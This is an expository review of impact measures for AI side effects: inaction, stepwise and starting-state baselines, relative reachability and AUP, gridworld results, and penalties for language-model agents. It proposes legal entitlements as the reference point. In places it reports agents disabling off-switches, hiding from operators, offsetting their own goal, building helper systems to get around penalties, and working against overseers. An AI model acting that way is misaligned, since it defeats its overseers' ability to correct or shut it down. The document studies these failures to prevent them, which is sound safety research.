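# Legal entitlements as the reference point for measuring an AI's impact

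## What a side effect is and why measuring it needs a reference point

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an AI system causes that its task did not call for. Since about 2016, researchers have proposed discouraging side effects by subtracting an impact measure from the system's reward. An impact measure is a formula that scores how much the system has changed the world, and it has to compare the actual outcome with another outcome. Most proposals use the outcome if the AI had done nothing, a choice with known faults. Property and tort law offer a different reference point because they already define what belongs to whom and what people may not do to each other without permission.

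The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an early research agenda for the field. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much numerical reward as it can. If it is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase without any malfunction, because the quickest route gets the most reward and knocking over the vase doesn't reduce it.

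A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can subtract points for breaking it, but a robot could damage many other things in the room. Amodei and colleagues mention shorting out an electrical socket and denting the walls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which turned the problem into small test environments, adds scratched furniture and people in the way, and describes writing explicit constraints for all of these as "labor-intensive and brittle". A list that works in an office may also be useless on a factory floor.

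A reward function gives zero value to anything it omits, so a system that maximises it will accept a large disruption to an omitted thing in exchange for a tiny gain on the task. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about the environment. The task part is fairly easy to write, since the designer has the task in mind, but the environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong. The paper connects this with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A machine that reasons about actions needs to know what will stay the same as well as what will change.

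Economists face a version of this problem with contracts. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible state of the world, and nobody can write one. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to AI, arguing that a complete reward function would need the right value for every pairing of input and output, which is impossible because there are too many possible outcomes. Reward functions are therefore incomplete contracts, and the practical problem is what should fill the gaps.

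### The penalty and its three parts

Knocking over furniture is a bad idea for a cleaning robot, a painting robot and most other robots. Amodei and colleagues took this as a reason to look for a general remedy, and the most direct one they considered was to penalise "change to the environment" as such. Lindner and colleagues give a formula that covers most of the later proposals:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d\big(s_t,\; b(s_0, s_{t-1}, t)\big)$$

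Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time step $t$, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward that the designer wrote down, such as points for delivering the box. The rest is the penalty, which consists of the baseline $b$, the deviation measure $d$ and the weight $\lambda$.

The baseline is the state that the formula compares with the actual state. Depending on the proposal, designers compute it from the starting state $s_0$ and the time elapsed, or from the previous state, $s_{t-1}$. The baseline is meant to separate what the AI did from what would have happened anyway. If the formula compared the room now with the room at the start, a colleague who moved a chair would raise the robot's penalty, and the robot would have a reason to stop the colleague. Designers therefore prefer a hypothetical baseline, usually one in which the AI does nothing.

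The deviation measure turns the difference between the baseline state and the actual state into a number. A crude measure counts the objects that are out of place. A subtler one, relative reachability, counts the situations the AI could have brought about from the baseline state but can no longer bring about from the actual one. A smashed vase, which nobody can restore, is therefore a larger deviation than a vase moved to a shelf. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) introduced the separation between baseline and deviation measure and traced different faults to each. For instance, some deviation measures do not distinguish large irreversible harms from small ones, whichever baseline a designer uses.

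The weight $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task. An invented example shows why $\lambda$ is hard to choose. Delivering the box earns 10 points, and each step loses 1. The straight route takes five steps and breaks the vase, while the route around it takes seven. The baseline is the room as it would be if the robot had never moved. At the end, the deviation measure makes a single count of the objects that differ from their counterparts in the baseline.

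| Plan | Task reward | Objects changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 5 | 2 (box, vase) | 5 − 2λ |
| Round the vase | 3 | 1 (box) | 3 − λ |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ below 2, the robot goes through the vase, and with λ above 3, it does not move at all. It goes round the vase, as anyone would want, only when λ is between 2 and 3. A designer who tried 3.5 and then 1.5 would see a useless robot followed by a destructive one. Lindner and colleagues warn of this jump, and report an earlier observation by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely. The range is narrow in this invented case because the count of changes includes the box, although moving the box was the task. If the count leaves out the box, every λ above 2 sends the robot round the vase, so the designer no longer has to find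 a narrow range by tuning.

### Why low impact looked simple

An AI has low impact when it does its task and otherwise leaves the world as close to the baseline as it can. The idea is attractive because it seems to avoid ethics. Building an AI that does good requires somebody to say what good is in enough detail for a machine, while building one that changes little might only require counting changes.

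There is also reason to think the count would track what people care about. People have arranged rooms, streets and institutions to suit themselves, so a random disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average for this reason, and Lindner and colleagues treat a penalty on large changes as a rough approximation of the environment part of the reward. This is plausible as a claim about averages, but an AI that optimises against a count will look for the individual cases where the count doesn't match the harm.

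Counting an AI's effects requires deciding what the units are. A spinning fan, for example, can be described as a constant feature of a room or as one that is always changing. The weather is so sensitive to small disturbances that an AI that moves at all will eventually produce different weather than if it had stood still. If all of those differences count, every action carries an enormous penalty and the AI does nothing. If the designer lowers λ until the AI can work again, the penalty may no longer prevent serious harm. People would mind if a delivery robot caused a hurricane but not if it shifted next month's clouds, though both are differences in the weather.

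Lindner and colleagues give a more practical case. An AI controls a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to the production rate. Several reactions yield the product, each with its own waste, and the penalty depends on the mass of waste released compared with an idle plant. This gives the AI an incentive to pick a reaction with high output and little waste by weight, even if most of that waste is toxic and another reaction would release only harmless oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight, λ, does not help, because a high value leads the AI to shut down the plant and a low one does not change which reaction it picks. The same measure also discourages benefits, since it would penalize the AI for capturing carbon dioxide alongside its work, even at no cost.

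More abstract measures have similar problems. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how precisely an agent's possible actions control its possible future states. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses adds at most one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. A bystander who writes down everything the agent does raises empowerment to its maximum, even though hardly anything has happened. An agent could also lower its empowerment by destroying the vase now, because it would then no longer have the option of breaking it later.

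One response is to let the deviation measure weigh changes by their value. Some measures do this by comparing how well various goals could be served from the actual state and from the baseline state. But somebody has to choose those goals and their weights, and may choose them badly, which was also the problem with the reward function. Lindner and colleagues regard the problem of how to specify value here as unsolved. Measuring impact therefore requires a judgement about what matters, and designers still have to choose where to get that judgement.

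Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, meaning costs that fall on people outside a decision. They see no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Ideally, they would want an AI that understands the interests of all the people around it and does not harm them, but in 2016 they thought practical systems of that kind were a long way off. Elsewhere in the paper they use a cruder test, in which a cleaning robot should throw out things that probably belong to nobody, such as stray sweet wrappers, and put aside things that might belong to someone, such as stray phones. This test is based on ownership, so the robot does not have to work out how much anybody would miss the phone.

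### The legal terms

An entitlement is a legally protected claim that a person or an organisation has over a thing, a body or some other interest. Ownership is one kind of entitlement. Property law settles who holds which claims over things, including the right to keep others out or off. Tort law deals with civil wrongs, such as injuring someone or damaging what they own, and lets the injured party demand a remedy from whoever is responsible. Boeglin (2026) observes in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* that tort and property law require even people with no contract or other special relationship not to infringe each other's rights, such as bodily autonomy and the right to exclude people from private property.

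Consent is permission from the person who holds the entitlement. It can make an act that would otherwise be a wrong an ordinary one, as when a landowner invites someone onto a lawn where they would otherwise be trespassing. Damages are the money a wrongdoer has to pay, normally to make up for the loss. Courts can sometimes add punitive damages, which leave the wrongdoer worse off than if the wrong had never happened, or order disgorgement, which takes away the wrongdoer's gains. The principal is the person or organisation for whom somebody else acts, here the one for whom the AI carries the box.

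An AI cannot at present owe such duties itself. As Boeglin notes, nobody can sue an AI system for breach of contract or prosecute it for a crime. This is a limited obstacle, because the relevant entitlements belong to the people around the AI. The owner of a vase has a claim to it whether a person, a dog or a robot passes by.

The vase in the earlier example may belong to the principal, who has said that the box is urgent and the vase expendable. It may belong to a colleague who has said nothing, or its owner may have thrown it away, so that nobody has a claim to it any longer. A measure that counts broken objects gives all three cases the same score, because the physical event is identical. Breaking the vase is a legal wrong only if it belongs to the colleague. Similarly, toxic waste from the chemical plant that drifts onto a neighbour's land may well infringe the neighbour's rights, while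 a release of oxygen ordinarily would not, regardless of how much each weighs.

Existing law could supply the reference point that impact measures lack. On this proposal, the entitlement baseline, an AI has an impact when it crosses somebody else's entitlement without that person's consent. Shifting a cloud or moving a box counts only if it does this. The designer no longer has to decide which changes matter, because legislatures and courts have already decided many of those questions, for better or worse.

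### Where the idea comes from

The proposal draws on two lines of work that have developed mostly apart. One is the research on impact measures that followed the 2016 paper, in which researchers have looked for baselines in the AI's hypothetical behaviour. The other is research on what AI designers can learn from law and contracts. An influential paper in this second line, circulated by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield in 2018 and published in 2019, discusses the vase directly. In a passage that Boeglin quotes, they argue that people make contracts "in an environment filled with rules and institutions", not on a desert island. Those institutions already settle whether it was wrong to knock over the vase while carrying out the task. The designer's failure to mention the vase is an ordinary contractual gap, which society has long-standing ways of filling.

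Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also call for tools with which a robot could "assign negative weight to actions classified as sanctionable by the community". This is similar to the penalty term in an impact measure, but it is based on custom and social disapproval as well as law. The entitlement baseline is narrower because it uses only law. It is somewhat more precise, because courts and statutes record property and tort rules in a way that nobody records office etiquette, but it leaves out anything protected by etiquette and not by law.

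Boeglin develops the point into a general case for legal alignment, his term for using legal norms and reasoning to shape how AI systems behave. His answer to the vase example relies on a term of reasonableness implied in the instruction to the robot. That term explains what the robot owes the person who gave the order. It explains less directly what the robot owes the colleague who owns the vase, which depends more on the duties between strangers in tort and property law. Boeglin also suggests that developers could study legal remedies, including disgorgement and punitive damages, when they decide how large a negative reward should be. He is concerned there with deterring misconduct, though, and does not define impact.

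*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this second line of work and lists property and tort law among the bodies of law that designers could make AI systems follow, as if the systems were human actors. It describes legal alignment as a "lower bound" that other approaches to alignment would complement. Compliance in this sense is a constraint that an action either meets or violates. An impact measure must also quantify how much larger one violation is than another and weigh the result against the value of the task. No published proposal appears to use legal entitlements as the baseline of an impact measure.

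## The inaction baselines and where they fail

Between 2012 and 2020, researchers studying side effects mainly used three baselines. They compared the actual world with the world as the AI found it, as it would be if the AI had never acted, or as it would be if the AI had skipped only its latest action. Each later baseline fixes a fault in the one before it but has a fault of its own.

### Three baselines

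Let $s_t$ be the actual state at step $t$, and let $T_\varnothing$ stand for one step of the world during which the AI does nothing. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, use roughly this notation for the baseline state $b_t$:

| Baseline | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $b_t = s_0$ | The world when the AI began |
| Inaction | $b_t = T_\varnothing^{\,t}(s_0)$ | The starting world after $t$ steps in which the AI does nothing |
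| Stepwise inaction | $b_t = T_\varnothing(s_{t-1})$ | The actual world one step ago, plus one step in which the AI does nothing |

The starting state is the oldest of the three baselines. In 2012, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel had learning agents preserve their ability to return to where they started, and others later did the same. This works in a room where nothing moves unless the robot moves it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Victoria Krakovna's team at DeepMind used a simulated restaurant to show what happens when things change on their own. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The robot only has to reach a certain square. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so a robot penalised for losing the ability to restore it has a reason to take the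 dish off the belt. The researchers call this behaviour interference.

The inaction baseline removes that reason, because the customer also eats the sushi if the robot does nothing. It comes from Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), and they regarded it as the most natural comparison for a powerful AI. Their baseline is a world where the AI was never switched on. They imagine that the switch-on signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the future given that the signal arrived with the future given that it did not. Without the gas, the second possibility would have zero probability and the comparison would be undefined. Later researchers instead used an action that does nothing. This is easier to program but slightly different, because a robot that is switched on and idle can still be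 in somebody's way.

Another conveyor belt example shows the fault of the inaction baseline. A vase is about to fall off the end of the belt and break, and the robot gets 50 points for lifting it off. In the baseline world the vase breaks, so from then on the intact vase counts as a deviation at every step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step of deviation loses the robot 1 point and that 18 steps remain. A robot that leaves the rescued vase alone finishes with 32 points. One that collects its reward and puts the vase straight back on the belt might lose only 2 points and finish with 48. This is undesirable offsetting, because the robot undoes the result it was there to achieve.

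*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. At every step, the AI's action is compared with doing nothing from the current state, which includes whatever the AI has already brought about. The robot is penalized at most once for lifting the vase, because the intact vase then becomes part of the baseline. Doing nothing always carries zero penalty. The baseline also allows for people's responses to the AI, because it treats the world as continually changing in response to what the AI does.

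Comparing single steps misses delayed effects. If a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. An inaction rollout fixes this by simulating what happens if the AI does nothing further. The impact measure runs one simulation from the state after the action and another from the baseline state, then compares the two. The vase breaks only in the first, so the measure penalizes the robot for the breakage when it puts the vase down.

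### How the measures put a number on the difference

Most of the deviation measures from this period build on what the agent could still do. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps the agent needs to get from state $x$ to state $y$ when it follows policy $\pi$, a rule that picks an action in every state. The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

$$\rho(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

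where $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 when the agent is already in $y$ and 0 when it can never get there. If $\gamma_r$ is exactly 1, distance makes no difference, and only irreversible losses count.

The simplest measure is unreachability, $1 - \rho(s_t; b_t)$, or how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It jumps to its maximum of 1 after any irreversible act. A robot that has to break eggs for an omelette therefore incurs the full penalty when it breaks them, and setting fire to the kitchen afterwards would not increase it.

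Relative reachability, which Krakovna's team proposed, avoids this by averaging over all possible states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\rho(b_t; s) - \rho(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

A room with two vases, each intact or broken, and a robot that can stand in either of two places has eight possible states. With both vases intact and $\gamma_r = 1$, the robot can reach all eight. After breaking one vase it can reach four, so the deviation is 4/8, or 0.5. After breaking both it can reach two, so the deviation is 6/8, or 0.75. Unreachability would be 1 in either case.

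Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which can be random and need have nothing to do with the task. For each of them, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect to collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and pursued that goal from then on. The penalty adds up how much an action changes these amounts compared with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

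$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The idea is that breaking useful things makes many goals harder to reach, including goals nobody thought to write down. Because the penalty uses the absolute value of the difference, it also penalizes the agent for becoming more able to reach its goals. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that is about to be switched off can improve its prospects for almost every goal by hiding from its operators, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize hiding. Krakovna's team pointed out a drawback, which is that such a penalty can also discourage the agent from making desirable changes.

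The future-task reward, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turns the penalty into a bonus. The reasoning is that side effects matter because people may want something else done in the same place afterwards, such as putting flowers in the vase. The agent therefore earns extra reward for leaving future tasks achievable:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_t, b_t) = \beta\, D(s_t) \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_t),\, N_i(b_t))}\big]$$

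Here $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, $N_i$ is the number of steps needed to complete it from a given state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The weight $\beta$ sets the importance of the future, while $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. The maximum in the exponent keeps the agent from interfering, because the agent gets credit for a future task only up to the level at which an idle agent could have completed it. Nobody can serve the sushi again after the customer has eaten it, so the agent gets no credit for saving the dish. If the environment is deterministic, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

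### Experiments in miniature worlds

The experiments of 2018 to 2020 mostly took place in gridworlds, board-like environments a few squares across, each built to expose one fault. Krakovna's team combined the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, trained an agent for 10,000 episodes with each combination, and averaged the results over 20 runs. For every combination they tried eight penalty weights and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designer wanted. This selection favored the penalties, since a designer outside the laboratory has no such score, so the failures are more informative than the successes.

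In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1, because it usually had no reason to touch the dish. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both lowered the score to 0, so the penalty itself caused the harm. Both inaction baselines scored close to 1. On the belt with the vase, ordinary discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline, because the agent put the vase back on the belt. Every measure did well with the stepwise baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability also passed with the inaction baseline when it counted only losses, because lifting the vase is reversible and incurs no penalty for the agent to offset. In a further test, the shortest route to the goal pushed a box irreversibly into a corner. The unreachability measure failed this test with every baseline.

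Turner and colleagues changed one design choice of AUP at a time and tested the variants in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Variant | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with stepwise baseline and planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
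| AUP with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP that counts only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability with inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

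The row for AUP without planning shows how much the rollouts matter. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 point per step, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the off switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for escaping shutdown is therefore 1 point when AUP compares single steps, but about 250 when it uses a rollout in which the agent stays idle and is shut down.

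The same experiments show why the weight λ should stay below 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty fraction is then exactly 1, so finishing the task earns $1 - \lambda$ points, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. With λ below 1, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects in the crate test. Turner and colleagues took this as a sign that the ability to reach one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to reach others.

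*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on a larger scale in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for building or removing cells of certain colours, and the reward ignored green cells. With a single auxiliary goal, generated by a small neural network from random exploration, AUP caused 28% of the side effects of an unpenalised agent on the easiest building task. On a harder building task it caused 63% and earned less reward than the unpenalised agent, and on a removal task it prevented only about a quarter of the damage. It did best where new cells kept appearing at random, with 39% of the side effects and 111% of the reward. A penalty on differences from the starting state worked well in static worlds, but in this changing one the agent wandered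 about and usually earned nothing. AUP's agent stopped moving when the researchers raised its penalty weight far enough.

SafeLife scored side effects by the distance between the final pattern of green cells and the pattern that would have developed without the agent. Because this score defined a side effect as a departure from inaction, these figures can show how closely an agent approximated an idle one, but not whether inaction is the right baseline.

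Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in a similar set of gridworlds. With an approximate version that could scale to larger problems, the agent interfered with the sushi in 64% of episodes without a baseline and 5% with one. In a puzzle with three boxes, it left about one box stuck per episode, compared with three for an agent without the future-task reward. Together, the experiments show that a designer can prevent interference and undesirable offsetting in worlds built to display them, which Krakovna's team called a bare minimum.

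### The open door

In the example of the vase on the belt, a good robot does not undo its own work. In other situations it should undo part of what it has done, but the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens the front door because it has to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase.

When the robot opens the door, the rollout predicts that the vase will break, and the robot receives a penalty. Once it is outside, the comparison restarts from the current state. If the robot now did nothing, the door would stay open and the vase would break, so walking away matches the baseline and adds no penalty. Shutting the door does not cancel the earlier penalty. Under a measure like AUP, which counts gains as well as losses, shutting it may even add another, because the vase then survives when in the baseline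 it breaks. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly because it compares the house with one in which the robot never opened the door, so the robot can avoid the penalty for a broken vase by closing the door behind it.

So the inaction baseline encourages all offsetting, while the stepwise baseline encourages none. Lindner and colleagues distinguish good offsetting, which undoes the side effects of a means, from bad offsetting, which undoes the goal itself. Opening the door was a means of getting to the shop, so undoing its side effects is desirable. The survival of the vase on the belt was the goal of the task, so undoing it is not. Neither baseline includes this distinction, since both describe only what the world would be like without certain actions.

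Krakovna and colleagues suggested getting the information from the task reward. The designer would keep the inaction baseline and reward the robot for every moment the rescued vase remains intact, instead of once for lifting it. The robot would then lose more than it gained by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent accept other damage to keep it. Many tasks have no finished state to reward, because the reward accumulates as the work goes on. And an agent that continues to receive reward after its work is done has a reason to resist being switched off.

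They conclude that offsetting is unsolved and that there is "a crucial need for a new baseline", one that would let the robot shut the door but stop it from returning the vase to the belt. They sketch a solution that uses a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent could offset any effect except those downstream of the goal. This requires a correct graph of the environment and a task with a definite goal, and they leave other tasks as an open problem.

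Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the comparison restarts after a fixed period instead of after every step. Within that period the robot would still have a reason to close the door. The compromise is based on the observation that undoing something a minute later is usually harmless, but undoing it years later can do severe damage because other people have made decisions that depend on the change. A fixed period only approximates when reversal becomes harmful, since people may come to rely on the change within an hour or not at all.

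### When doing nothing is dangerous

A cleaning robot can usually stop moving without causing harm, but Lindner and colleagues use the case of a car that stops steering on a motorway to show that inaction can be a disastrous standard. The stepwise baseline is especially vulnerable because, at every moment of the drive, the comparison world is one in which nobody is steering, so a crash is the default outcome. Krakovna's team had noticed a consequence of this in their own proposal. On a winding road, a self-driving car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee over its passenger, because in the baseline the coffee spills anyway when the car leaves the road. The older inaction baseline has the same problem if the AI takes over a car that is already moving.

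Another difficulty is that rollouts assume the agent takes one action and then does nothing, which makes any action that needs a follow-up look terrible. Lindner and colleagues mention a robot that jumps and, in the simulation, cannot prepare to land. They would rather simulate what the agent intends to do next, but how to do that is an open question.

The example reflects a disagreement about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, under which the AI harms neither its surroundings nor itself. Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because an agent does not cause the things that would have happened without it. On this view the baseline is only for identifying what the agent caused, and safety has to be ensured by other means. The two views agree about a robot passing through a restaurant. They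 disagree when the AI already controls something, such as a car at speed, because most people would blame the driver for the harm that results if the AI does nothing.

A better baseline for the car would be to keep following the road, as Krakovna's team suggested, though they added that such behaviour is hard to define independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues propose that experts write a safe fallback for each application, but concede that this takes time and is not always possible. A car's fallback is no use to a ventilator or a power station, so somebody would have to list the proper conduct for every job. Impact measures were attractive because they promised to make such lists unnecessary.

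### Worlds in which every action looks large

Chaotic systems magnify tiny disturbances, which causes problems for any comparison with a hypothetical world. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The two worlds differ enormously, but it would be odd to call the breakfast a high-impact action, since many other trivial events could have tipped the result.

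The problem grows with the AI's ability, because a system with an excellent model of the world can trace consequences much further. A weak system cannot predict the election result and so does not count it. Lindner and colleagues observe that nobody would want to fix this by making the AI worse at prediction, because it needs prediction to avoid real harm. They add that sensitivity does the most damage when ordinary actions, such as moving about, have outsized effects. If only unusual acts such as firing a weapon had such effects, a penalty that blocked them would barely limit the AI's usefulness.

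Armstrong and Levinstein's answer has two parts. The AI describes the world by a very long list of coarse variables, for instance the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. It then compares probabilities instead of particular histories. If $V$ is one possible combination of values, $X$ means that the AI was switched on and $\neg X$ that it was not, the impact is

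$$\max_V \big|P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X)\big|$$

An AI that nudges the weather in a direction it cannot predict leaves these probabilities almost unchanged. One that takes over the world's industry would have to disturb some of the millions or billions of variables. Lindner and colleagues found this approach promising, but in 2021 they knew of no concrete method for it. They also doubted that coarse variables would be enough. The weather affects coarse variables too, and an advanced system might do better by changing its own description of the world, in which case the designer would no longer choose the variables.

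Comparing probabilities also conflicts with the reason for having a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe a visitor who walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. They want the robot to leave the visitor alone in those cases and to avoid breaking the vase in the other nine. That requires a comparison with what this particular visitor was going to do. If the baseline is only a 10% chance of a broken vase, a robot that restrained every visitor and smashed the vase itself one time in ten would match it on that variable. Assigning responsibility therefore requires comparing individual outcomes, which is vulnerable to the chaos that comparing probabilities avoids. Krakovna and colleagues could not see how to make the exact comparison outside a simulator, where the random events can be replayed.

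### The judgement of value that remains

Even with a perfect baseline, the deviation measure would still have to reflect which differences matter. Naiff and Goel relay an argument against defining this in purely physical terms. An AI calculates that its work has put the Earth very slightly off balance and that this will shift the orbits of the planets in a billion years. Measured by the mass it displaces, that effect is far larger than the death of every human being. A measure can rank the two correctly only if it includes a judgment about what people care about.

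Lindner and colleagues object that somebody has to choose the goals and their weights. This objection applies even to measures that seem neutral. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, and in the future-task experiments every state was an equally likely goal. Equal weighting is also a judgement, and an odd one, because nobody cares about most arrangements of matter.

These measures also consider only the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a study of how neural networks might learn and preserve care for others, makes this point about AUP and the future-task reward. A robot with a master key could lock the staff out of their office without losing any option of its own, since it can still open the door. This limitation hardly shows in gridworlds, because a crate in a corner is stuck for everyone. It matters more the more an AI's abilities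 differ from those of the people around it.

Tying the measure to the agent also creates a loophole. If a penalty discourages an AI from becoming more powerful, the AI can build a second system that does the powerful things for it. Naiff and Goel report an analysis finding that such helpers get around limits on gaining abilities but not limits on losing them. The helper has to be outside the AI's control when it starts to act, or its abilities would count as the AI's own.

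### Newer penalties for language-model agents

By 2026 the systems in question were language-model agents, which use software tools to send messages, edit files and run commands. Several research groups applied the older ideas to these agents, improving the penalties considerably but changing the baselines much less.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, dealt with the choice of λ. Their method keeps the form of AUP and replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller language models that score each possible action. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a designated fallback action $a_0$. The method then adjusts λ after every step:

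$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

In this rule, $\ell_t$ is the harm observed at step $t$, from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets how much the weight λ changes at each step. With both $\alpha$ and $\eta$ at 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.09 and a step without harm lowers it by 0.01, so λ levels off when about one step in ten is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average harm cannot exceed $\alpha$, whatever situations the agent meets.

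Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which human annotators have marked unethical choices. In one game, an agent without a penalty committed violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned 54 points on average. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9% and the average fell to 49 points. An agent that always chose the fallback committed no violations and earned 35. A separate experiment on software repair used an agent that sometimes worked against its overseers, and the rate of harm stayed within four percentage points of each target. Designers therefore no longer have to search for a narrow range of useful weights, at least where someone can observe the harm soon after it happens. Overman and Bayati note that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes because it learns from past violations.

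The fallback action serves as a baseline, and the proof assumes that it does no harm. In principle, a designer can handle the case of the car by naming "follow the road" as the fallback. The method does not settle how to find a harmless fallback, which Overman and Bayati list among their limitations. Because the text adventures have no option to do nothing, Overman and Bayati used the available action with the fewest ethical violations. That choice requires a list of violations, which came from the benchmark's annotation scheme. In the software experiment, four different fallbacks all gave rates within 1.1 points of the target. This shows that the adjustment of λ is robust to the choice of fallback, but it is little evidence of which fallback would be right.

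*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses no comparison world. It trains agents with a reward for completing the task and an immediate penalty for each forbidden action, which a fixed program of rules detects. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the rules flagged destructive commands such as deleting whole directories or dropping a database. A small open model issued 3.71 harmful commands per episode when trained on results alone and 0.66 when trained with the penalty. The penalty-trained model also took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not simply become passive. Both versions completed roughly one task in ten. Because the model was too weak to solve most of the tasks, we can't tell from this result how strong agents would trade success against harm on this benchmark.

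When Li and Shi trained with the penalty and no reward for results, success fell to zero in every run, because the safest way to break no rules is to do nothing. They call this old problem the inaction trap and recommend penalising specific acts, never a lack of progress. Their penalty is easy to compute and needs no prediction of what would have happened otherwise, so chaos and offsetting do not affect it, but it covers only what somebody has listed. The owner may have asked for a directory to be deleted, and a rule based only on the command and the machine's state has to encode that permission separately.

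Other work judges actions by whether they can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts them into four classes: those that change nothing, those that another action exactly undoes, those that someone can compensate for at some loss, and those beyond repair. It argues that better planning cannot reduce the loss from irreversible steps and that only better tools can, such as ones that come with a way to cancel. *POLAR* (2026) uses a similar scale to screen tool calls before they happen. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full score, one that can only be compensated for loses part of it, and one that uses something up for good or has effects outside the system scores zero. Both methods measure against the state just before the action. If a database doesn't change between calls, that state is the same as the one after a moment of inaction, so both methods refine the deviation measure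 but keep the baseline. They also don't separate wanted actions from unwanted ones, since sending a colleague the report she asked for is as irreversible as sending her an insulting message.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, require each tool's effects to be declared in advance. A tool may compute something, read data, write data that someone can later correct, or do something destructive. Sending an email counts as destructive because the sender can't undo it. An agent behaves safely if it reads data before changing it, never repeats an action that would create a duplicate, and gets the user's confirmation before doing anything destructive. A program can check these rules by replaying the record of the agent's actions, without comparing the outcome to a hypothetical world. In their main test, an untrained small model deleted things or sent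 messages without confirmation 94 times.

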